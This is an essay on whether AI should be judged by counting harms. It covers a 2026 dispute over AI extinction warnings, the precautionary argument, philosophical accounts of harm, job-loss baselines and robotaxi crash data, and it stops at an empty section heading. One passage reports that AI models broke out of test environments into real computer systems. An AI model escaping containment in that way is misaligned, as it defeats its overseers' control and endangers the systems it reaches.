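# Judging AI by the harm it does, and the moral case for caution about a technology that could transform society

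## What is the dispute about AI's harms and risks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people otherwise use their own judgement, such as drafting letters, reading scans, sorting job applications or operating other software. One main concern is the harm that systems now in use cause or help to cause, such as a biased refusal of a loan, surveillance of the wrong person, or fraud using a cloned voice. The other is that more capable systems might later bring about a catastrophe, up to human extinction. People disagree about which of these concerns should guide laws, research money and public attention, or whether both should. Two ethical questions underlie this disagreement. The first is whether a technology that changes a whole society can be judged by adding up the harm it does. The second is whether ignorance of its effects gives its makers a moral reason to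 go slowly.

### The quarrel of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and gave his reasons on the social platform X. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as writing that Anthropic and his earlier employer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI that outdoes people at nearly every intellectual task, and it is self-improving if it does the research that makes its successors better. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes his most widely repeated statement, that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

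That sentence is a claim about what colleagues believe, and two colleagues confirmed it the same night. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Hubinger then narrowed his claim to future systems. In a follow-up that HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces in English, he wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improvement.

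The post passed 150 million views within two days, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the affair as a doom loop.

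Many of the sceptical replies were accusations of hype. TRT Haber's *Anthropic araştırmacısı* reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested companies might use such statements as marketing before a sale of shares. Coxon's conduct counts against that explanation in his case. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so.

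A subtler version of the charge is that warnings about AI can promote it even when they are sincere. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He borrows Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", meaning criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it, and argues that a machine able to destroy humanity also looks worth enormous investment. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made the same point in October. The technology newsletter Big Technology carried the counterargument that the warnings prompted calls for hearings and pauses, which could hurt both companies just as they prepared to sell shares. Neither side produced figures on how such warnings affect investment, so the claimed effect remains a conjecture.

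Other critics thought the warnings were sincere but wrong. The psychologist Gary Marcus accepted that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies think, but saw less reason to think those people know how a clever machine would get from having a motive to killing every human being. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus says he has never seen anyone in that circle address the question with sophistication. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, complained that the public was judging the warnings as either "true" or "insincere" and overlooking the possibility that they were "sincere but simply wrong".

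### The positions of 2023

Much of this repeated a dispute from three years earlier. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people eventually signed. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Their concerns included propaganda and job losses as well as losing control of civilisation.

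The statement of 30 May 2023 was narrower. Its signatories included the computer scientists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a single sentence, printed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They did not rank that risk against the harms AI was already causing.

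Two weeks before the statement on extinction risk, the Oxford scholars Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) warned of science fiction "dressed up as science" and asked for attention to today's problems. The day after the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if the industry leaders who signed believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once. In early summer, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line the philosopher Price (2023) quotes and attacks in *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

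Those exchanges fixed three positions.

People who put present harms first say that these harms are real and documented, while catastrophe is conjecture. Many also argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by ethicists who think projections of distant disaster do the public a disservice for this reason. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, goes further and calls such talk a method of defence. In this account, the tobacco companies of the 1950s sowed doubt about evidence of harm, whereas AI companies flood public debate with possible future risks.

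People who put possible catastrophe first do so because of how severe it could be. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," Coxon wrote. The signatories of a Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in September 2025, wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". By then the demand had grown from a six-month pause to a ban with conditions for lifting it.

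The remaining position is that present harms and long-term risks both deserve attention. Price saw no reason to choose, since the same laws and regulators must deal with both. Brauner and Chan (2023), who take doomsday seriously, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the danger is no reason to stop talking about present harms. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in asking for laws against both. People who hold this view need not split effort evenly. A commentary from the think tank Brookings recommends spending most time and energy on more urgent risks, and preparing for the existential threat as systems approach human intelligence.

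Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit neatly into any of these camps. They reject the extinction argument, but they think governments spend far too little on defence against catastrophes such as pandemics and the collapse of computer networks, which AI could make worse. They also worry about slow damage, such as the decline of journalism as chatbots answer questions that once sent readers to news sites.

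### The terms

In everyday speech, harming someone means leaving them worse off in something that matters to them, such as their health, money, freedom or reputation. A man who loses his savings to a scammer using a cloned voice has been harmed. Philosophers dispute what "worse off" should be measured against, and whether a society can be harmed beyond the harm to its members.

A choice is made under *risk* when the chooser knows the probabilities of the outcomes, as in roulette, and under *uncertainty* when the chooser does not, as with the chance that a newly invented weapon will start a war. In ordinary speech, and in common phrases such as "catastrophic risk", people use "risk" for any chance of something bad, whether or not its probability is known.

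A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that kills or ruins people on a very large scale, such as the pandemic that a 2019 World Health Organization and World Bank report warned could kill 50 to 80 million people. An *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid that left no survivors would be a clear example, and a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be another. A *transformative technology* changes how a society works as deeply as industrialisation did, as the steam engine did. It need not threaten extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a "normal" technology, expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution, but no more.

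*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing £100 has an expected value of minus £10. The political scientist Mekelberg points out that someone who hears of a 10 per cent chance of rain may leave the umbrella at home, but that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is much more serious. Taken at face value for a world of eight billion, Hubinger's figure comes to 800 million expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never live. Price proposes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable chance of a disaster that threatens the species. By the same arithmetic, that limit corresponds to 800 expected deaths.

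Both sums need a probability to start from. Under uncertainty nobody has one to enter, except by guessing.

### The argument for caution

The letters and Coxon's posts contain the parts of a moral argument that does not depend on Hubinger's number. Laid out in order, it runs:

1. AI may change society in ways that are severe and irreversible.
2. Nobody can reliably estimate how probable this is.
3. The people who would bear the consequences have not agreed to run the risk.
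4. Waiting keeps options open, because a society can release a technology later but may be unable to take it back.
5. So those who build AI should hold back until they can show that it is acceptably safe.

Each of the four premises has its opponents, and so does the step to the conclusion.

The dispute over severity is mostly about extinction. Seymour denies that a language model has goals of its own any more than a thermostat does, which removes the motive from the usual story of a machine turning on its makers. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that today's AI agents, programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to do next and then do it, can become superintelligent on their own. But he argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm". He was referring to the previous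 summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Critics of this kind can accept that the change may be severe, but they can more easily dispute whether it would be irreversible.

People disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probability. Hubinger offers an estimate, while Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics. Sceptics usually offer this as a reason to discount the warnings, but in this argument it supports the second premise and is a reason for more care. Price gives the precedent of the space shuttle *Challenger*, a machine its engineers knew well. Before it exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed at a chance of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put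 it nearer one in 100. How far to trust a p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, is a separate question.

Consent has been part of the complaint about AI since 2023, when signatories of the pause letter objected to leaving decisions about it to "unelected tech leaders". Coxon called Anthropic's strategy a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should decide on in a company's internal chat, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Few would say that the public has agreed to AI, but people dispute whether it has to, since no society asked everyone's permission before adopting electricity or the car. Opinion polls do little to settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many Americans voice concern about AI when asked, but only about half a percent name it, or technology generally, as the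 country's most important problem.

Most practical objections are to the idea that waiting keeps options open. Coxon says people at Anthropic believe that if they do not develop the technology first, someone less careful will, and that holding back would therefore give up the one option that matters. Coxon thinks agreements between American laboratories have become more feasible, and that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Delay also means forgoing benefits. Mekelberg mentions earlier diagnosis of disease and machines that take over dangerous jobs, though he too wants a pace slow enough for societies to decide where they want AI at all.

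Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because the premises describe a situation, and a duty follows from them only with a moral rule about what people may do to others without knowing the odds. The usual candidate is the precautionary principle, which has several formulations. The conclusion also puts the burden of proof on builders, who must show that an activity is safe before it goes ahead. People disagree about how heavy that burden should be. The signatories of 2023 wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Newport would stop work only on agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, and would leave most current uses of language models alone.

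## Can a change to a whole society be judged by counting harms?

To show that a system is acceptably safe, its builders have to show that it does little harm, and their critics have to show the opposite. Both need to know what harm is and how to add it up. This is easy enough for one car crash but much harder when a technology changes how millions of people work, learn and deal with each other, partly because philosophers disagree about what harm is.

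### Two accounts of harm

In *Harm to Others*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1984) asked what conduct a state may make a crime. In his sense, a person has an interest in anything whose fate leaves her better or worse off, such as her health, her income or her good name. An act does her the kind of harm that concerns the criminal law if it sets back one of those interests and also wrongs her, by violating a right of hers without justification or excuse. A baker who wins a rival's customers with better bread sets back the rival's interests but wrongs nobody, while a baker who burns down the rival's shop also violates the rival's rights. Elsewhere Feinberg grants that an earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, though in the usual legal sense only people can cause harm.

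The other main account, the counterfactual account, defines harm by a comparison without requiring a wrong. According to Hanna's *Harm* (2015), an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of it. The closest possible world is the one where the event is removed and as little else as possible changes. If w₀ is how well her life would have gone without the event and w₁ is how well it goes with it, the harm is w₀ − w₁. Carlson (2018) defines a benefit by the same comparison with the sign reversed. Accounts of this type are the dominant ones, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a summary of a critical paper by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh.

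Measuring harm by subtraction appeals to people who want to assess a technology's effect, because it gives each harm a size and the sizes can be added. But it gives odd results in three kinds of case, all of which matter for AI.

Omissions are the simplest case. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by subtraction Batman has harmed him, which hardly anyone believes. By the same reasoning, a company that develops a good program for reading scans and never sells it harms every patient whose tumour the program would have caught. Some people will accept that conclusion, but if asked why, they are likely to say that the company owed the patients something. Their judgment then rests on a duty, and they are again relying on Feinberg's notion of a wrong.

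Pre-emption is another problem for the counterfactual account of harm. If a gunman kills a man whom a second gunman would have shot a moment later, the victim would have been no better off without the first shot, so on this account the first gunman did him no harm. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, reports that this has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the account, or even the notion of harm, though he thinks a revised version can cope. The same problem arises with AI. Coxon reported a belief at Anthropic that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway. If that is right, the account implies that a laboratory that releases a dangerous model harms nobody, because a rival would have released one just as bad, and each rival can say the same. The British philosopher Derek Parfit proposed that several acts that together make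 people worse off can be wrong even if no single one of them does. This lets us hold the industry responsible for the harm, but leaves open how much of it belongs to any one company.

De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, traces both problems to one cause. Defenders present the account as neutral about what makes a life go well, but people rely on unstated views about this when they judge cases. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, answers five objections to the account, including the one that matters most for long-lasting social change.

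That objection is Parfit's non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later they would have had a different child. Anything that changes where people work, whom they meet and when they marry therefore changes who is born. This creates a problem for the intuition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. The entry explains that choosing a careful environmental policy over a reckless one very probably does not make any particular future people better off, but instead brings a different and better-off set of people into existence.

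A technology that transforms society changes which people are born, and does so on a huge scale. Suppose a woman born in 2090 hates living in a country where AI systems make most of the decisions. Without AI she would almost certainly never have been born, so we can't compare her welfare with what it would have been otherwise. Provided her life is worth living, AI has not harmed her on the counterfactual account, and the same holds for nearly everyone else alive by then. The further ahead we look, the fewer people we can count as harmed, even if society gets much worse.

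Parfit concluded that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. He proposed that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. Other philosophers change the account of harm. Rabenberg's *Harm* contrasts the counterfactual view with a historical one, which compares a person's state with her own earlier state, and with Seana Shiffrin's, which needs no comparison because it defines a harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. The woman of 2090 had no earlier state, so she cannot be harmed on the historical view, but she can be on Shiffrin's if her situation is bad enough. However, identifying a condition as harmful in itself does not give us a number to weigh against the benefits.

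### Fewer jobs than what?

The baseline is the state of affairs used for comparison. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the roughly 33.4 million it would have if employment had kept to its 2005–19 path. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers write; employers never hired them.

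Suppose a woman finished her degree in 2025 and hoped to join an accounting firm, but the firm opened no junior posts that year because software now does the routine work. On the historical view she has lost nothing, since she never had the job. On the counterfactual view AI harmed her if she would otherwise have got a post and has found nothing as good, but she cannot know whether she would have got it. If fifty people would have applied for a single vacancy, all fifty could claim that AI harmed them, and forty-nine would be mistaken. On Feinberg's view she has suffered a setback to her interest in starting a career, but the firm violated no right of hers by not advertising a job, so there is no harm for the law to address.

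The 1.5 million figure also counts missing jobs, not people out of work. Many of the people who would have filled those jobs must be doing something else. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The size of the gap depends on the trend line. An earlier estimate, *Three Million Missing Jobs* by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, covers finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Employment in those industries grew 1.9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019. Extending that trend to early 2026 gives a shortfall of roughly 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, twice the number in the November study. The two estimates also seem to cover different groups of workers, because if 3 million jobs is 8 per cent of the trend figure, that figure is more than 37 million. A comparison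 with past employment needs no trend line and sounds much milder. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported in February that employment in these core white-collar industries had fallen 1.9 per cent from its peak in November 2022.

Levanon says the right benchmark is the level "if generative AI had never arrived". A trend line doesn't quite show that, because it assumes that earlier growth simply continued, while his benchmark includes everything that happened except AI. The November researchers themselves name higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy pandemic hiring as possible contributors. Levanon answers the pandemic explanation well by pointing out that employment in these industries had returned to its old trend by late 2022, and that the information sector, where technology firms had over-hired, accounts for less than a tenth of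 the gap. Interest rates are harder to rule out, because they began rising in 2022 and affect banks and consultancies as well as software firms. The latest figures add to the uncertainty. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services led job openings in October, though the hiring rate held steady. If those vacancies are filled, some of the missing jobs may only have been delayed.

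Harm can also be measured against what ought to have happened, a baseline no statistical agency can supply. Axios noted that output in these industries kept growing while employment shrank, so someone was gaining. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Our accounting graduate may have lost little or nothing compared with a world without AI, but a good deal compared with a world that had adopted AI and followed Sperling's advice. Both comparisons are legitimate, and choosing between them is a moral decision that a statistician has usually made before anyone sees the number.

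### Gross harm and net effect

Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent, has unusually good figures. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The benchmark for human drivers over the same distance is 3.77 per million miles. That works out to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers. The gross harm is the 182 crashes, including those for which another driver was to blame, and the net effect is about 841 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82 per cent.

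A gross count of harms can mislead badly on its own. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), an article for truckers, reported that Waymo's cars featured in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California this year up to 19 November. The article does not give Waymo's share of the driverless miles, so the count does not show whether its cars crash more often than other driverless cars. Operators of driverless cars must also report contacts that an ordinary driver would ignore. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of 736 such crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The institute's own comparison, over some 50 million miles, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for human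 drivers. This broadly supports the company's headline figure, although in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'.

The net figure also depends on a baseline. Waymo built the benchmark from police records for the same kinds of street, adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raised it to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, discussing the IIHS study, that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The advantage over a sober and attentive driver would be smaller. Waymo's rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the reduction is 90 per cent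 in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix.

Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" on those roads. Three had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get round police cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The 82 per cent figure covers other roads, so it is not evidence for or against the regulator's concern.

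Even if the net figure is exactly right, it offsets harm to some people against harm avoided for others. Nobody can identify the people who would have been injured in the 841 crashes that did not happen, and those people do not know they escaped. The people in the 182 crashes that did happen can be identified, and some of them would have got home safely if the cars had not been on the road. A cyclist with a broken leg might object that she got nothing in return for it. Most people would still accept the trade, I suspect rightly, because refusing it would mean many more broken legs. But the net figure does not justify the trade by itself. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that if the service is to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer".

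### What a count leaves out

When a technology prevents a crash, the benefit appears in a count of harms as a lower total. Many other benefits don't appear at all, such as a blind man's first journey alone across a city or a tenant's free advice about a lease. Databases of AI incidents record only what went wrong, and their totals can rise merely because more people use the technology. Jobs can count as a benefit too. The Western Journal's *It's Not All Doom and Gloom* (2026) relays an estimate by The Economist that AI had created about 1 million American jobs since mid-2023, against about 200,000 layoffs that employers attributed to it. This estimate and the estimate of 1.5 million missing posts can both be true, because layoffs are different from jobs that were never created.

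A total also doesn't show who is harmed. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it barely changed. If young people lose the chance to enter a profession while older colleagues with AI tools become more productive, the total effect may be positive, but the young may still have a grievance.

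Some wrongs involve no loss. Suppose a city uses cameras with face recognition to follow a man for a year, and no official ever opens the record. He never finds out, and his life goes exactly as it would have otherwise, so w₀ − w₁ is zero. Many people would still say the city has wronged him. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) give the example of a driver who speeds recklessly through a town and hits nobody. They define an ethical risk of AI as the possibility that someone connected with a system will fail in an ethical responsibility to someone else, whether or not injury follows.

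Douglas and colleagues are mainly concerned with dependence. Some people decide what risks an AI system will run, some benefit, and others are merely exposed to the risks, often with no say. A pedestrian who never hails a robotaxi still depends on the developer's decisions about how cautiously it drives past her. Borrowing from republican political theory, Douglas and colleagues hold that this puts her at risk of domination. For republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit, domination means living under a power that another person can exercise as he pleases, and their usual example is a slave whose master happens to be kind. In Douglas and colleagues' view, the pedestrian is protected from domination by developers accepting responsibility towards the people their decisions affect and being accountable for those decisions.

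One could count these cases as harms by listing privacy and independence among a person's interests, as Feinberg's account allows. Douglas and colleagues discuss this move and record a warning that equating harms with wrongs hides the cases where there is one without the other. The move also has a practical problem, since a list of interests that grows whenever someone feels wronged soon stops excluding anything.

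A society can lose something even when no particular member does. In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from societal harm, which damages an interest that society holds over and above the interests of its members. If a benefits office settles claims with software its own staff cannot explain, every claimant may receive the right sum, but the public can no longer check that officials apply the law, so the rule of law is weaker. Individual lawsuits are a poor remedy because people may not have lost enough to sue or may not know that anything has happened. Smuha looks to environmental law, which has long dealt with such damage through impact assessments, public access to information and wider rights to go to court.

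The rule of law may matter only because it protects people, in which case "societal harm" is shorthand for future harm to individuals. Even then, no one knows how to estimate those harms, and a count made in the year the software arrives will include none of them. The damage can also build up over years, which is part of what Atoosa Kasirzadeh means by accumulative risk.

A recent complaint from mathematicians fits none of these headings. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

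Mathematics has never produced more theorems, so it is hard to say who is worse off. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers a way to explain what might be lost. His *After Virtue* (1981) describes a child who plays chess only for the sweets an adult has promised. The sweets are an external good, because the child could get them in other ways. Chess also has internal goods, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and the pleasure in it, which a person can have only by playing. If machines deliver correct proofs faster than anyone can learn why they work, mathematics could produce more of its external goods and fewer of its internal ones. Chess itself is somewhat reassuring, because people still enjoy the game even though computers have beaten the world's best players since 1997. But the parallel may not hold, because universities pay mathematicians partly for theorems, whereas nobody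 employs chess players for the sake of the moves. The members of a practice also have no obvious claim on everyone else to keep it as it was.

Some religious critics judge AI by whether it respects human dignity, not by counting harms. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. His predecessor Francis told a gathering of technologists in 2023 that the dignity of every man and woman should be the key criterion for judging new technologies. In Catholic teaching, people have this dignity simply because they are human, and they cannot lose it or trade it away. Francis told the leaders of the G7 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. That judgment would hold even if there were evidence that an autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

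Critics think the word "dignity" adds little. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that in medical ethics it means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy, and that writers would do better to say so. People also appeal to dignity to support opposite conclusions. One person finds it degrading for a machine to wash a disabled man, while the man himself may find it degrading to need another person to do it. Still, many people object to some uses of AI on grounds of dignity, and making the AI more accurate would not remove that objection.

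### The defence of harm

Each of these additions makes it harder to say when a government may step in, and that is the best argument for staying with harm. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may rightfully use power over a member against his will only to prevent harm to others. Feinberg's liberalism is nearly as strict. Arneson summarises it in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* as the view that the only good reasons for criminal prohibition are wrongful harm and wrongful offence to others, and that a person who consents suffers no wrong.

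An earlier debate shows why claims of societal harm should meet a strict standard. When a British committee recommended in 1957 that the law stop punishing private homosexual acts between men, the judge Patrick Devlin objected that a society may protect its shared morality as it protects itself against treason, which was in effect a claim of societal harm. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that societies fall apart when private morals change. Anyone who wants to restrict AI on the grounds that it damages trust or the meaning of work should likewise be ready to offer evidence of the harm to society.

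Outsiders can also check measurements of harm. Waymo publishes the identifying numbers of the crash reports it uses so others can repeat its calculations, and the IIHS, which selected crashes differently, got an injury figure within a percentage point of Waymo's. A regulator can require a developer to bring its injury rate below a threshold and check whether it has. It is much less clear what evidence would show that a developer had stopped dominating pedestrians or violating their dignity.

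But the defence depends on harm being a clearer idea than it is. In *The harm principle*, Holtug (2002) observes that if every negative effect on a person counts as harm, the principle no longer protects anybody's liberty. He then tries several narrower definitions in terms of welfare and finds that none gives a plausible principle, which leaves definitions that include moral judgements. Joseph Raz went further. As Tahzib explains in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, Raz held that judgements about harm already depend on judgements about people's rights, so we cannot use harm to work out what rights people have. In the accounting graduate's case, whether the firm harmed her in the sense that matters to the law depended on whether she had any claim to the job.

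I think harm still matters after these objections, but in a smaller role. Mill and Feinberg were asking when a state may force people, and a narrow, public test suits that question despite what it leaves out. They were not asking whether a change is good, or whether a company behaves decently in making it. A parliament can fund apprenticeships, and a mathematical society can set rules for its own journals, without proving wrongful harm. A legal ban on building a kind of AI does need a similar justification, though the risk of harm can be enough, as with reckless driving.

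### When a technology changes the standard

All this assumes that the people judging keep the same values. But a technology can change those values, which philosophers of technology call technomoral change. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues explored this in 2009 through an imagined pill against obesity, an example that has since become less hypothetical. Besides reducing weight, an effective drug can change what people think about willpower, about who is to blame for being fat, and about whether those who decline the drug deserve sympathy.

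The mechanical ventilator is a standard historical example. Before it, someone who had permanently stopped breathing was soon dead by any definition. With ventilators, some patients' hearts kept beating after their brains had stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed treating such patients as dead, and many countries later adopted this definition in law. A surgeon who removes a beating heart from one of them today saves a life, but under the older definition of death the surgeon would be killing a patient. A count of the harm done by transplant surgery therefore depends on whether it uses the definition from before or after the change.

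John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), sort the ways technology changes morality. Technologies give people new options, make decisions easier or harder, create new relationships, shift burdens, expectations or power within old ones, and change how people see a situation. Conversational AI could plausibly do all of these. If a patient chatbot is available at any hour, a friend who is sometimes busy may come to seem a poor friend. Jeroen Hopster and colleagues, in *Pistols, Pills, Pork and Ploughs* (2022), ask when such shifts amount to a moral revolution. One of their cases is the contraceptive pill, which separated sex from childbearing and so helped to weaken the old rules about sex before marriage. Many people in 1960 would have listed that as a harm, though many of their grandchildren would list it as a benefit.

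Whose values should we use to judge AI's effects in 2060? People have often been wrong to resist moral change, so today's values may mislead us. But if we use the values of 2060, we would count people's contentment with a technology as evidence in its favour, even if it made them content by dulling their sense of what they had lost. Using only values that both generations share, such as freedom from pain, is safer but leaves out most of the dispute. Looking at how people's values changed seems more promising to me. A change of mind that people reach through argument and experience deserves more trust than one that a company engineered to keep them using its product, though real changes usually involve both.

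The American philosopher L. A. Paul describes a version of this problem for a single person. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines someone with the chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have done it say that they love it and that a mere human cannot understand. On the ordinary theory of rational choice, she should pick the option with the highest expected value. Paul raises two difficulties. The experience is epistemically transformative: she cannot know what it is like until she has had it, so she has no value to put into the calculation. It is also personally transformative: it will change what she cares about, so even if she knew what it was like, she would not know whether to judge it by her present preferences or the vampire's. Paul thinks that choosing to become a parent has the same structure. She suggests choosing instead by asking whether one wants to discover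 what the new life and the new self would be like.

The part of Paul's argument about knowledge carries over only weakly to a society. Paul is concerned with a person who wants to choose authentically, from her own point of view, and for whom other people's reports are not enough. Governments do not choose that way, and should not. They should base public decisions on statistics about people's health, income and contentment. A society can also try a change in one region or watch a neighbouring country go first, though not when a technology spreads everywhere at once.

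The point about changing values applies even more strongly to a whole society. Suppose that people now value their present way of life at 10 and a life among AI companions at 4, but that after twenty years with the companions they would value the two lives at 3 and 9. Whichever life they choose, they will end up with values that favor that choice, so asking them afterwards whether they are glad will not show which choice was better. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that individuals facing this problem give some weight to the preferences of their past, present and future selves. In principle a legislature could do the same for generations, but someone would have to set the weights.

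The problem is worse for a society than for one person. A person who becomes a vampire remembers being human, but a society changes its values largely because the old die and the young grow up with the new arrangements. Most of those who eventually approve of the change will therefore never have held the old values, and many would never have existed without the change, for the reason Parfit gave. Some citizens will also keep the old values and have to live in the new society anyway. Paul's advice is also hard to follow on behalf of others. A woman may decide to find out who she would become, but it is doubtful that a government, let alone a company, has the right to decide that for everyone.

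Societies have one advantage over Paul's chooser, who becomes a vampire all at once. They usually change in steps, so people can stop partway and argue about the change while many still remember how things were before. This helps only if the change is slow enough to notice and can still be undone. Even then, each step slightly alters the values people use to judge the next, so a society that approves of every step may end up somewhere it would have refused to go at the start.

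## How much harm has AI done so far, and what does that record show about the future?

People who want to stop partway through a change need to know how it is going, but nobody has a total of the harm AI has done. Police and hospitals routinely record road deaths, but the public learns about harm from AI mostly through news reports, which volunteers, researchers and one intergovernmental body have collected.

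### What the collections contain

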